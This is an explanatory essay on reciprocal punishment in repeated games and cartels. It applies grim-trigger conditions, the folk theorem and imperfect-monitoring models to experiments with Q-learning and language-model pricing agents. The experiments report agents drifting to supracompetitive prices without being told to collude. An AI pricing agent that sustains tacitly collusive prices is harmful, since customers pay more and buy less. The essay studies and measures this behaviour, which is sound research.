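# Reciprocal punishment in cooperation and in cartels, and what reciprocity in AI agents says about collusion

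## Repeated dilemmas, price competition and pricing agents

In the theory of repeated games, a reciprocal player is more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperated than after the other defected. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly and either could gain in the short term by cheating, the prospect of retaliation can keep both honest without a contract or a court. Economists who study cartels know that reciprocity can also hurt customers, because sellers who watch each other's prices and respond to cuts with cuts of their own can keep prices high.

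Researchers now test AI agents in these repeated games, and some firms have started to let AI set prices. If reciprocal punishment sustains both cooperation and cartels, a highly reciprocal AI agent might be a collusion risk. This assumes that an agent which punishes defection in a small game with two moves would do something similar in a market, and that high prices in a market depend on punishment. Testing these assumptions requires some terms from game theory and the economics of competition.

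### The dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (the "reward"). If both defect, each gets 1 (the "punishment"). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets 0 (the "sucker" payoff). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses these labels. Any numbers in the order temptation > reward > punishment > sucker create the same dilemma. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Two players who both see this get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains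 by changing alone. Many treatments also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs. Here 3 is more than 2.5, so the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

When a dilemma is repeated, players can base each move on what happened before. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash commented on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that could always continue for another round, and saw that players can treat the chance of the game ending much like an interest rate.

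The discount factor, written δ, captures both ideas. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A stream of payoffs $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ is then worth

$$u_0 + \delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots$$

so that a reward of 3 in every round is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. At δ = 0.95 that comes to 60; at δ = 0.5, only 6. One can also read δ as the probability that another round follows, in which case the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$, or 20 at δ = 0.95. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the present round and is back in the one-shot game. The more weight the future carries, the more a player has to lose from a rival who follows a trigger strategy, a rule that cooperates until it observes a defection and then punishes.

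### Why high prices are a form of cooperation

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms bidding for a city's building contracts. Each can bid high or low. If both bid high, they share good margins and get a payoff of 3 each. If only one bids low, it wins the job and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both bid low, there is a price war and each gets 1. For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which bidding high is the cooperative move. The payoffs leave out the city, which pays higher prices when the firms cooperate.

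Real price competition offers more than two prices, so the experiments need a market with some structure. Most of those on pricing algorithms borrow the one that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built for a pair of competing firms. Both set their prices at the same moment in every period. The number of units that firm $i$ sells follows a logit formula, a standard model of how buyers choose among similar products:

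$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Product quality $a$ is 2 for both firms, each unit costs 1 to make, and the differentiation parameter μ is 0.25. A lower μ would make the products closer substitutes, so a small price gap would move more buyers to the cheaper one. The last term in the denominator, with $a_0 = 0$, represents the option of buying nothing. Firm $i$'s profit per period is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

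Two prices serve as benchmarks. If both firms charge the competitive (or Nash) price, about 1.47, neither can increase its profit in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximizes their joint profit. It is higher because a single owner of both products would count the sales that a cut in one price takes from the other product. That owner would set the markup over cost to $\mu/(1-q_1-q_2)$, while a firm maximizing only its own profit sets it to $\mu/(1-q_i)$.

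Putting these two prices into the demand formula recovers the dilemma:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Place in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 | Temptation |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | Reward |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | Punishment |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.118 | Sucker |

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same ordering in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a simpler model with linear demand in which each firm can again set only a collusive or a competitive price.

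The market matches the matrix game well but not perfectly. In the matrix game, a defector earns 5 instead of the reward of 3, a gain of two-thirds. In this market, dropping to the competitive price gains only about 9 percent. A smaller cut would earn more. Against a rival charging 1.925, the most profitable single-period price is about 1.66, which earns 0.41. Defection and the response to it can therefore vary in degree in a market, which is one reason to doubt that behaviour in a two-move game carries over directly.

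What the customers pay is also easy to work out. When both firms move from the competitive to the monopoly price, buyers pay about 31 percent more per unit, and the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent. On the usual measure of consumer surplus for logit demand, customers lose about 0.39 per period while the two firms together gain about 0.23. So cooperation between the firms is a transfer from customers plus a pure loss on top. (In the original story, too, someone outside the game bears the cost of the prisoners' solidarity.)

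### The price index

Raw prices are hard to compare across markets, because the benchmarks move with the number of firms. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, runs the same market with four sellers, which puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05. The price index solves this by placing the average price $\bar p$ on a scale between the benchmarks:

$$\frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}$$

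where $p^N$ is the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A price of 1.60 scores about 0.28 with two firms and 0.37 with four. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, report their results on this scale, under the name "collusion index".

Calvano and colleagues use the same construction with profits in place of prices, and readers easily confuse the two measures, which can differ a lot. If both firms charge 1.70, the price index is 0.50, but the firms already collect about 71 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, since profit flattens out near its peak. Above the monopoly price, buyers leave and profit falls while the price index keeps rising. Lee found that markets made up entirely of a small GPT model captured none of the monopolist's extra profit and would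 have looked competitive on the profit measure alone, even though their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

### Two kinds of pricing agent

A Q-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the version that Calvano and colleagues tested, a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period, and an action is one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The agent therefore stores a value estimate for each of 3,375 combinations of 225 situations and 15 prices. After every period it revises one estimate by taking a weighted average of the old estimate and a new figure, which is the profit just earned plus δ times the highest estimated value in the next situation. It sets prices at random at first and relies more on its estimates over time. The program starts with no information about demand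 and no instruction to collude. With mid-range settings, a pair of agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take over two thousand years at one price a day, so any practical use would have to start with training in simulation. After training, the agent's strategy is a lookup table that gives a price for each pair of last-period prices, and a researcher can examine every entry.

A language-model pricing agent is a language model that reads a market history as text and replies with a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put such agents into the same market and ran each trial for 300 periods. In every period, the model receives its goal (to maximise long-run profit), its unit cost, some text that discourages very high prices, and a record of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit.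 It also receives the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period, since it keeps no other memory between calls. It then writes out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The prompt leaves out the demand formula, the fact that the competitor is also a machine, and any mention of retaliation or price wars. The agents have no channel to each other except their prices.

The two designs have opposite strengths for studying reciprocity. The Q-learning agent can react only to the last period, but researchers can inspect its whole rule. The language model can react to a price cut from fifty periods ago and can put a conditional threat into words. The sample prompt that Lee prints, for example, includes an illustrative plan to hold at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00. Only an experiment can show whether the next price follows from such a plan. The designs also handle patience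 differently. For the Q-learning agent, δ is a number in the update formula, while Keppo and colleagues wrote it into the language model's prompt as part of the objective. The instruction affected prices, with pairs told to use δ = 0 pricing at about 1.47 and pairs told to use 0.95 settling near 1.80.

Pricing behaviour also depends on the prompt, memory and output format a language model is given, so a finding about an agent's pricing applies to that whole setup and not to the model alone. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents set high prices when they posted one price per period after reading raw histories that included rivals' prices. Agents that issued a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own results, moved toward the competitive level when they played each other.

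It is unclear how far firms already delegate pricing in this way. Keppo and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Vend, which let the model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and to Delta Airlines, which announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares. In the vendor blueprints that Bichler and colleagues describe, the agent only prepares a price change, and a human operator approves it.

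### High prices, tacit collusion and cartels

An explicit cartel is based on an agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's competition authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. This was plainly illegal, and using an algorithm made no legal difference.

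In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because of how each expects the others to respond to a price cut. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), coordination, whether tacit or explicit, typically requires a common understanding, a way to monitor whether firms stick to it, and credible punishment for those that do not. The law treats tacit collusion much more leniently than explicit cartels. In the 1993 Brooke Group case, the U.S. Supreme Court called tacit collusion a process "not in itself unlawful", and the law firm Winston & Strawn describes current US law as still requiring further conduct that points to an agreement. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that software which arrives at collusion without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman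 Act, the main US statute against cartels. British law allows slightly more scope to intervene, since the CMA may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without first showing that the firms had any understanding.

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, and it can result from incompetence. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. Agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than agents that had both. An agent without memory cannot punish others, so these agents had probably failed to learn their best option. Calvano and colleagues therefore refuse to infer collusion from high prices alone. They use the word only for prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. They also argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm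 that missed easy profits.

Others think the cause of high prices doesn't matter. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and colleagues as saying that the harm comes from high prices, whatever policy or learning process produced them, and Keppo and colleagues agree. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations. The outcome view seems right about harm, since a customer who pays 1.80 is equally worse off whether or not sellers would have retaliated against a price cut. But reciprocity is about how agents respond to each other. If prices would stay just as high without the threat of retaliation, then an agent's readiness to retaliate isn't keeping them high, and measuring that readiness wouldn't help predict them.

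## One incentive condition behind cooperation and cartels

The threat of retaliation can keep prices high only if a firm that cuts its price would lose more from the retaliation than it gains from the cut. Game theorists write this condition as an inequality in the discount factor δ, and the same inequality applies to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and to sellers in a cartel.

### Cooperation under a grim trigger

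The easiest trigger strategy to analyse is the grim trigger, which answers a defection by defecting in every later round. Write T, R and P for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, and suppose both players use the grim trigger. If neither defects, each gets R in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects gets T once. The other player then defects forever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, which earns P per round from the next round on. Cooperation therefore holds if

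$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Delaying defection doesn't help, since a player who plans to defect in round ten will face the same comparison then. The sucker payoff doesn't affect the threshold, because a player who defects first never receives it.

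A player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, a stream of 2 points per round starting next round is worth 2 points now, so the player is indifferent. *Repeated Games*, the textbook chapter with the two construction firms, gives the averages on either side of this threshold. Against a grim trigger, a firm that always bids low averages 4 points per round at δ = 1/4 and 2 at δ = 3/4, compared with 3 from cooperating.

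The threshold depends on the payoffs. *ECO316* (Osborne, 2017), a set of lecture slides on applied game theory, describes a classroom experiment in which two high prices pay 7 each, two low prices pay 3 each, and a lone undercutter gets 10. These payoffs give a threshold of 3/7, or about 0.43. After the tenth round, the game continued each time with probability 0.93, well above the threshold, so in theory the students could sustain high prices.

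Both players have to be willing to retaliate. Osborne points out that unconditional cooperation is a perfectly good reply to a grim trigger, since it also earns R in every round. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because the player facing the unconditional cooperator does better by defecting every time. Retaliation also has to be worth carrying out once the moment comes. The grim trigger passes this test easily. After a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and defecting is then the best reply. (Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if nobody gains by departing from it after any history, including one that contains a defection.)

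### The same inequality for a cartel

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proposed treating an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, as an endless sequence of ordinary games among the same players. In the strategies he specified, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe them, the firms stick to the profitable outcome until someone deviates, and then go back to the one-shot Nash equilibrium for good. This is a grim trigger for firms. Temptation becomes the profit from the best single-period price cut, reward the profit at the collusive price, and punishment the profit at the competitive price:

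$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{collusive}}}{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{N}}$$

Friedman argued that the usual notions of a threat make no sense in such games, and he called the nearest equivalent "temptation". The word fits the formula well because the inequality can hold without anyone announcing a threat.

Take first the case of identical goods, which Osborne works through for two firms. Both have the same constant unit cost, the cheaper firm gets every customer, and equal prices split the market. The competitive price is then equal to cost and earns nothing. If $\Pi$ is the monopoly profit and $n$ firms share it, each gets $\Pi/n$. A firm that shaves its price very slightly gets almost all of $\Pi$ for one period and nothing afterwards, so

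$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\Pi - \Pi/n}{\Pi - 0} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The minimum discount factor that sustains the cartel is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each extra firm leaves every member with a smaller share to lose and a larger share to gain by cheating. The value for two firms matches the prisoner's dilemma's 0.5 because in both cases the one-off gain from defecting happens to equal the loss in each later period.

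In the logit duopoly from the pricing experiments, a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. To four decimals, profit per firm is 0.2229 at the competitive price, 0.3375 at the monopoly price and 0.4117 for the best cut, to about 1.66. The cutting firm sells 71 percent more units at a markup that is 28 percent smaller. So

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} = \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} \approx 0.39.$$

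(The differences are small enough for rounding to matter. Profits rounded to two decimals give 0.37.)

Keppo and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form in their two-price model. Restricting the logit market to two prices would lower the threshold to 0.21, which understates how patient the firms must be, because a firm free to set any price would cheat at 1.66. Keppo and colleagues also prove that the threshold rises with the price the firms are trying to hold. In the logit market, holding a price of 1.60 requires a δ of about 0.10, and holding 1.80 requires about 0.26. With identical goods, by contrast, the threshold is the same for every price between cost and the monopoly level, because a lower price shrinks the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion.

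These thresholds are low. Most of the pricing experiments use δ = 0.95. A firm that discounts profits at 10 percent a year and resets its prices daily has a δ above 0.999, enough to satisfy the condition even with hundreds of identical competitors. So impatience probably doesn't stop firms that reprice often from colluding. It matters more whether rivals notice a price cut and whether the firms ever reach a high price to defend.

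Keppo and colleagues also tested the role of patience by pairing a language-model agent told to use δ = 0.95 with one told to use δ = 0. Strictly, the condition rules out any price above the competitive level for this pair, since both firms have to meet the threshold and an agent with δ = 0 never does. The average price over ten runs was 1.62, well below the 1.80 that two patient agents reached but still about 10 percent above the competitive price of 1.47. Part of that gap could arise even if the impatient agent only maximized its current profit. In a representative run, the patient agent charged about 1.65, and the most profitable single-period reply to that price is about 1.55. But the impatient agent charged 1.60. The result fits the theory in its direction, as the paper claims, but the agents don't switch from collusion to competition at a threshold.

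### The folk theorem

The grim trigger can sustain many patterns of play besides steady cooperation. Under a version of the folk theorem that goes back to Friedman, if a pattern gives every player a higher average payoff than a one-shot Nash equilibrium would, and the players are patient enough, then some subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game produces those average payoffs. The proof uses the grim trigger, in which everyone follows the pattern until someone departs from it and then plays that Nash equilibrium forever.

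Some of these patterns look nothing like cooperation. Suppose one player in the dilemma defects every second round while the other always cooperates. Over a long game, the first player averages about 4 points per round and the second about 1.5. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so a grim trigger can enforce this arrangement too, provided δ is at least about 0.84. The exploited player is the one who needs to be that patient. No equilibrium has the same player exploited in every round, because a player getting 0 each time could always switch to defecting and get at least 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ.

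Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version, in which each player only has to get more than the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds optimally. In the dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, the same as the Nash payoff, so the condition doesn't change. In the logit market, it is lower than the competitive profit because a rival can price below the competitive level, so harsher punishments can sustain more outcomes. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition so that players who carry out a punishment can be rewarded.

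The theorem identifies the outcomes patient players could sustain, but it doesn't predict which one they will reach. At δ = 0.95 the logit duopoly can sustain any price from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The 1.80 that the patient language-model agents settled on is within that range, but the theorem doesn't explain why they settled there rather than at 1.70 or 1.92. *Package deal*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, separates the problem of agreeing on terms from the problem of keeping firms to them. The incentive condition covers only the second. Firms that sell many products and differ in their costs and expectations about demand may never find common terms without talking to each other. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where firms can reach collusive profits without communication and of others where they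 would need it.

If two AI agents are patient enough and each would retaliate, they could hold a high price that they were already charging. Only experiments can show whether they would reach that price.

### Axelrod's firms and the Airtours conditions

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984), the book that made tit-for-tat famous, includes cartel-like pricing among the everyday examples of cooperation on its opening pages. A firm with only one other major competitor charges high prices in the expectation that the other will do the same, "to their mutual advantage and at the expense of the consumer". This example appears alongside a journalist who gives a source favourable coverage to get more leaks and US senators who trade votes. The economist James W. Friedman entered both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, and his program came seventh of fifteen in the first and 52nd of 63 in the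 second.

European courts arrived at similar conditions. In 1999 the European Commission blocked a merger between two British package-holiday companies, Airtours and First Choice, that would have left three large operators with about 80 percent of the market. The Commission expected the three to limit the number of holidays on offer, which would raise prices, without needing an agreement. If one operator offered more, the others could do the same and leave everyone with unsold holidays.

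Airtours appealed, and in June 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision. The judgment, available from the legal archive BAILII, sets out what the Commission has to prove in such a case:

- Transparency: each firm can see, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
- Deterrence: each firm knows that a competitive move would provoke the same move from the others, so that it would gain nothing.
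- No disruption from outside: the reactions of other competitors and of consumers would not undo the results of the policy.

The deterrence condition roughly states the inequality in words. The grim trigger assumes transparency, since a player who can't see a defection can't answer it. According to Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours First Choice merger*, the Commission failed on all three conditions, and on deterrence it had not clearly shown what retaliation a deviating operator would face. So the operators' general tendency to watch each other was not enough. Oxera argues that the conditions apply to any form of collusion, including explicit cartels, because a cartel that can't detect or deter cheating also struggles to keep its members in line.

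The European Commission connects these conditions to AI in its draft merger guidelines, published on 30 April 2026. The draft is meant to replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 (Slaughter and May, *New EC Merger Guidelines*, 2026). It raises the possibility that AI and algorithmic pricing will make markets more transparent and rivals easier to monitor (Reed Smith, *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*).

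### How far the two cases match

Within the model, players face exactly the same incentive condition in a useful partnership as in a cartel, because every step of the derivation still holds when the payoffs are relabelled. The inequality can't distinguish the two because it contains only the players' payoffs and leaves out any gain or loss to third parties.

A more practical difference is that the dilemma has only two players, while in a market outsiders can also act. Customers can stop buying and new firms can enter, which is why Airtours includes the outside-disruption condition. The logit model includes customers' reactions in its demand formula, but it has no entrants. Two agents that sustain a high price in that model might fail to do so in a real market, because a third seller outside the arrangement could undercut them.

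### Reciprocity as a strategy and as a preference

So far, players have retaliated only because it served their interests. In *Reciprocal Altruism as a Felony*, an essay on antitrust law, Wiley (1988) insists that self-interest also explains price fixing. Firms fix prices "strictly for the money", he writes, and he uses "reciprocity" to mean a strategy that is profitable only if competitors behave similarly.

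Reciprocity can also be a preference. Some players may want to repay kindness and unkindness for its own sake, even at a lower payoff. A simple model of repaying kindness subtracts $k$ points when a player defects on a cooperator, to represent how bad it feels. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to $5-k$, and the threshold becomes $(2-k)/(4-k)$, which is 1/3 at $k=1$ and zero at $k=2$. Above $k=2$, two such players who expect cooperation from each other will cooperate even in a single round. Two sellers like this could keep prices high without any threat of punishment.

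The unkind side of reciprocity is harder to observe in a dilemma game, because a vengeful player, a strategic player and a player who cares only about the present round would all defect after a defection. A market can separate punishment from short-term self-interest, because a firm can cut its price further than its own current profit justifies. Against a rival who stays at 1.66, the most profitable price is about 1.55. A firm that goes down to 1.47 gives up about 2.5 percent of its profit for that period. It may do this to discipline the rival in future periods or simply to hurt it.

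A preference for retaliation adds little to a grim-trigger strategy, since returning to the Nash equilibrium is already in everyone's interest, but it matters more for harsher punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin stress that the punishers must want to punish. Self-interested players may need the threat of a second punishment to make them carry out the first, then a third to enforce the second, and so on. Players who like to retaliate will punish without these further threats.

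A known end to the game also matters, because self-interested players defect in the last round, when there is no future left to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and, as Axelrod notes, the reasoning unravels back to the first move. But if there is even a slight chance that the other player will stick to a trigger strategy regardless of payoff, a self-interested player may gain by doing the same for most of the game. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, in a long enough game, an arbitrarily small chance of "irrationality" can support essentially any outcome that an endless game could, depending on which kind the players suspect. A few real reciprocators could therefore affect the behaviour of many players who care only about profit.

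The distinction applies differently to the two kinds of pricing agent. A Q-learning agent learns from profit alone, so if it retaliates, it has either learned that retaliation pays or made a mistake. A language model has learned from human writing, in which people often hold grudges, and might retaliate against a price cut even when that brings no profit. One could test this by setting δ below the threshold or announcing the final period. A strategic agent should then stop making costly punishments, and an agent with a preference for reciprocity should continue. The language-model pairs that priced at 1.47 when told to use δ = 0 look more like strategic agents. But they may just have been following the instruction to care only about the present, and an average price doesn't show how either agent would have responded to a price cut.

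## Detecting a defection or a price cut

The grim-trigger condition assumes that each player sees a defection as soon as it happens. This is true in a laboratory dilemma, because the experimenter shows each player the other's last move. In a market, a firm may learn of a rival's price cut weeks later, or may have to guess at it from its own falling sales.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a player notices a defection only after $k$ rounds. The defector then collects the temptation payoff T in each of those rounds before the punishment payoff P begins, so cooperation holds if

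$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{T(1-\delta^k)}{1-\delta} + \frac{\delta^k P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta^k \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The threshold is the familiar 0.50 if a defection is detected after one round, 0.71 after two rounds, 0.79 after three and 0.93 after ten.

The term $\delta^k$ is the discount over the whole delay, so calendar time matters more than the number of price changes. Repricing every hour doesn't make collusion easier if rivals still detect price cuts only once a month. But patient firms can sustain collusion even with long delays. In the logit duopoly, a firm that discounts profits at 10 percent a year would have to cheat unnoticed for almost ten years before cheating became more profitable than colluding.

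That figure assumes that punishment never ends. If punishment is temporary, a very patient player in the 5-3-1 dilemma breaks even when the cheating goes unnoticed for as long as the punishment lasts. The calculation also assumes that the victim eventually knows for certain what happened, but uncertainty is often a harder problem than delay.

### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and asked why they so often fail. He argued that enforcing a cartel agreement is mostly a matter of detecting price cuts, because a cut stops being profitable once rivals learn of it and match it. Firms that detect cuts slowly or incompletely have to settle for a price not much above the competitive level, where there is little to gain from cheating. In the logit duopoly with δ = 0.95, the firms can hold the monopoly price if cuts stay hidden for up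 to 18 periods, but with a delay of 45 periods they can still hold a lower price of 1.60.

A firm is more likely to be caught giving secret discounts if it gives them to more customers. If a rival learns of each discount with probability $p$, a firm that gives discounts to $n$ customers is caught with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.01$, this is 63 percent for 100 customers and nearly 100 percent for 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to charge the agreed price to many small buyers while secretly giving discounts to a few large ones.

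Rivals usually have to infer a price cut from the customers they lose. But when a government opens sealed bids in public, rivals can see the cut directly, and Stigler considered this the ideal way to expose price-cutting. The two construction firms bidding for a city's contracts can see each other's prices this way. In private construction, each building is a one-off purchase, and the losing firm often can't tell whether the winner undercut it. The same two firms might therefore collude successfully against the city but not against private clients.

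Customers also leave by chance. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare detecting a price cut to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. That could easily be bad luck, since it is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. At the same rate of loss, 40 out of 100 is 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and 400 out of 1,000 is almost 7. A noisy market therefore delays detection, because a firm needs time to gather enough evidence.

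Stigler worked through an example with ten sellers and 100 customers, each of whom stays with the same supplier 90 percent of the time. A firm suspects a rival when its own losses and that rival's gains are both more than one standard deviation above average. A cheater can then take sales equal to 5.4 percent of its normal volume from each of its nine rivals without arousing suspicion, for a total of nearly 50 percent. If the rivals pool their records, the total falls to about 29 percent.

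Across eight steel products in 1939, discounts from the list price were largest where the prices buyers actually paid varied most. Stigler took this as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting, though he did not consider the evidence strong. Discounts given to only some buyers would make prices vary whether or not poor information encouraged them.

Under Stigler's rule for suspecting a rival, an innocent firm will look guilty by chance in about one round in ten. He didn't work out what a cartel should do about these false alarms.

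### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, did work it out. In their model, several firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. No firm can see another's output. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on a random shock to demand that none of them observes. A low price could therefore mean that someone overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms follow this scheme:

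1. In normal periods, each firm produces its share of a restricted output, which keeps the price high.
2. If the market price falls below an agreed trigger price, every firm switches to its one-shot Nash output in the next period.
3. The firms stay at that output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price.
4. They then go back to the restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger.

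A firm that overproduces in a normal period earns more immediately, but it pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. The scheme is an equilibrium when the gain from producing slightly more equals the added risk of a war times the cost of the war. No firm then cheats, but demand occasionally falls far enough to set off a war by itself.

The firms know that nobody cheated, since each can work out that the others had no reason to. They start a price war anyway because if they let low prices go unpunished, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. Once the war has begun, producing the Nash output is each firm's best reply to the others.

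The same scheme can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma. Let $f$ be the chance of a false alarm in a round when both players cooperate, and let each alarm lead to $L$ rounds of mutual defection. Cooperation is then worth

$$V = \frac{P}{1-\delta} + \frac{R-P}{1-\delta+f\,(\delta-\delta^{L+1})}.$$

With the usual payoffs, δ = 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent and ten rounds of punishment, $V$ is about 53.6, compared with 60 without noise. An alarm lowers each player's present value by about 12.8 points, and a defection gains the defector 2. Defection is therefore deterred only if it raises the chance of an alarm by at least 16 percentage points, from 2.5 to about 18 percent. A stricter trigger catches more defections but also sets off more false alarms. The grim trigger gives a lower $V$, about 47, because the first false alarm ends cooperation for good.

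Green and Porter use similar numbers in an example with weekly prices. If a price war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting each week and lasts ten weeks, the firms have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail-freight cartel of the 1880s.

In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars help keep a cartel going, so they are not necessarily evidence that it keeps collapsing. Observers had often read them that way, and some concluded that the authorities had no need to intervene. If firms could monitor each other perfectly, the wars would never happen, and the cartel would be harder to recognize from its prices.

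The model requires a lot of coordination, because all the firms must use the same trigger price and the same length of punishment. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that the firms had explicitly agreed on these, although a tacit arrangement is logically possible.

In two papers from 1986 and 1990, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied more generally what players can achieve with noisy signals. They showed that an optimal scheme needs only two ways of continuing, the best and the worst that the players can sustain, depending on the signal. How much the players can cooperate depends on how well the signal distinguishes cheating from bad luck. Keppo and colleagues cite this work as the basis for their model of AI sellers with unequal access to data.

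### When one seller can't see the other's prices

Keppo and colleagues allow missed detections but no false alarms. If a seller cuts its price, its rival detects the cut with probability ρ, and both then price competitively forever. If the rival misses it, collusion continues. The threshold becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+\rho\,(R-P)},$$

where T, R and P are again the profits from cutting, colluding and competing. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 it simplifies to $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.67 when the rival detects half of all cuts and 0.91 when it detects a tenth. The relevant ρ is the rival's, so the seller with the poorly informed competitor is the one with more reason to cheat.

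To test the prediction, Keppo and colleagues ran markets of language-model agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods each time. A run ended early once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 periods in a row. Prices could meet this criterion without being high, and pairs with δ = 0 also met it.

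Two patient agents with full access to past prices ended up charging 22 percent more than the competitive price, compared with 10 percent for pairs with unequal patience. When both agents were patient but one saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price was 1.58, or 7 percent above the competitive price. In a representative run of this condition, the better-informed agent undercut the other, as the model predicts, ending at 1.55 while the other ended at 1.60.

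Missed price cuts are a less clear explanation of the result. At δ = 0.95, the formula implies that a 3.4 percent chance of detecting the most profitable cut would be enough to protect the monopoly price in the logit duopoly. The agent without price data could also have used its own sales figures to detect a cut, since demand in this market has no random component. If its rival had cut from 1.92 to 1.66, the agent's sales would have fallen by 41 percent. The same language model, when it was the only seller in a market, had learned to charge close to the monopoly price from its own sales alone.

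The run suggests that the less informed agent failed to notice an invitation to raise prices, which is a different detection failure from the one in the model. The agent chose 1.60 at the start for lack of data and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and then began to undercut, so the pair never reached a high price that needed defending.

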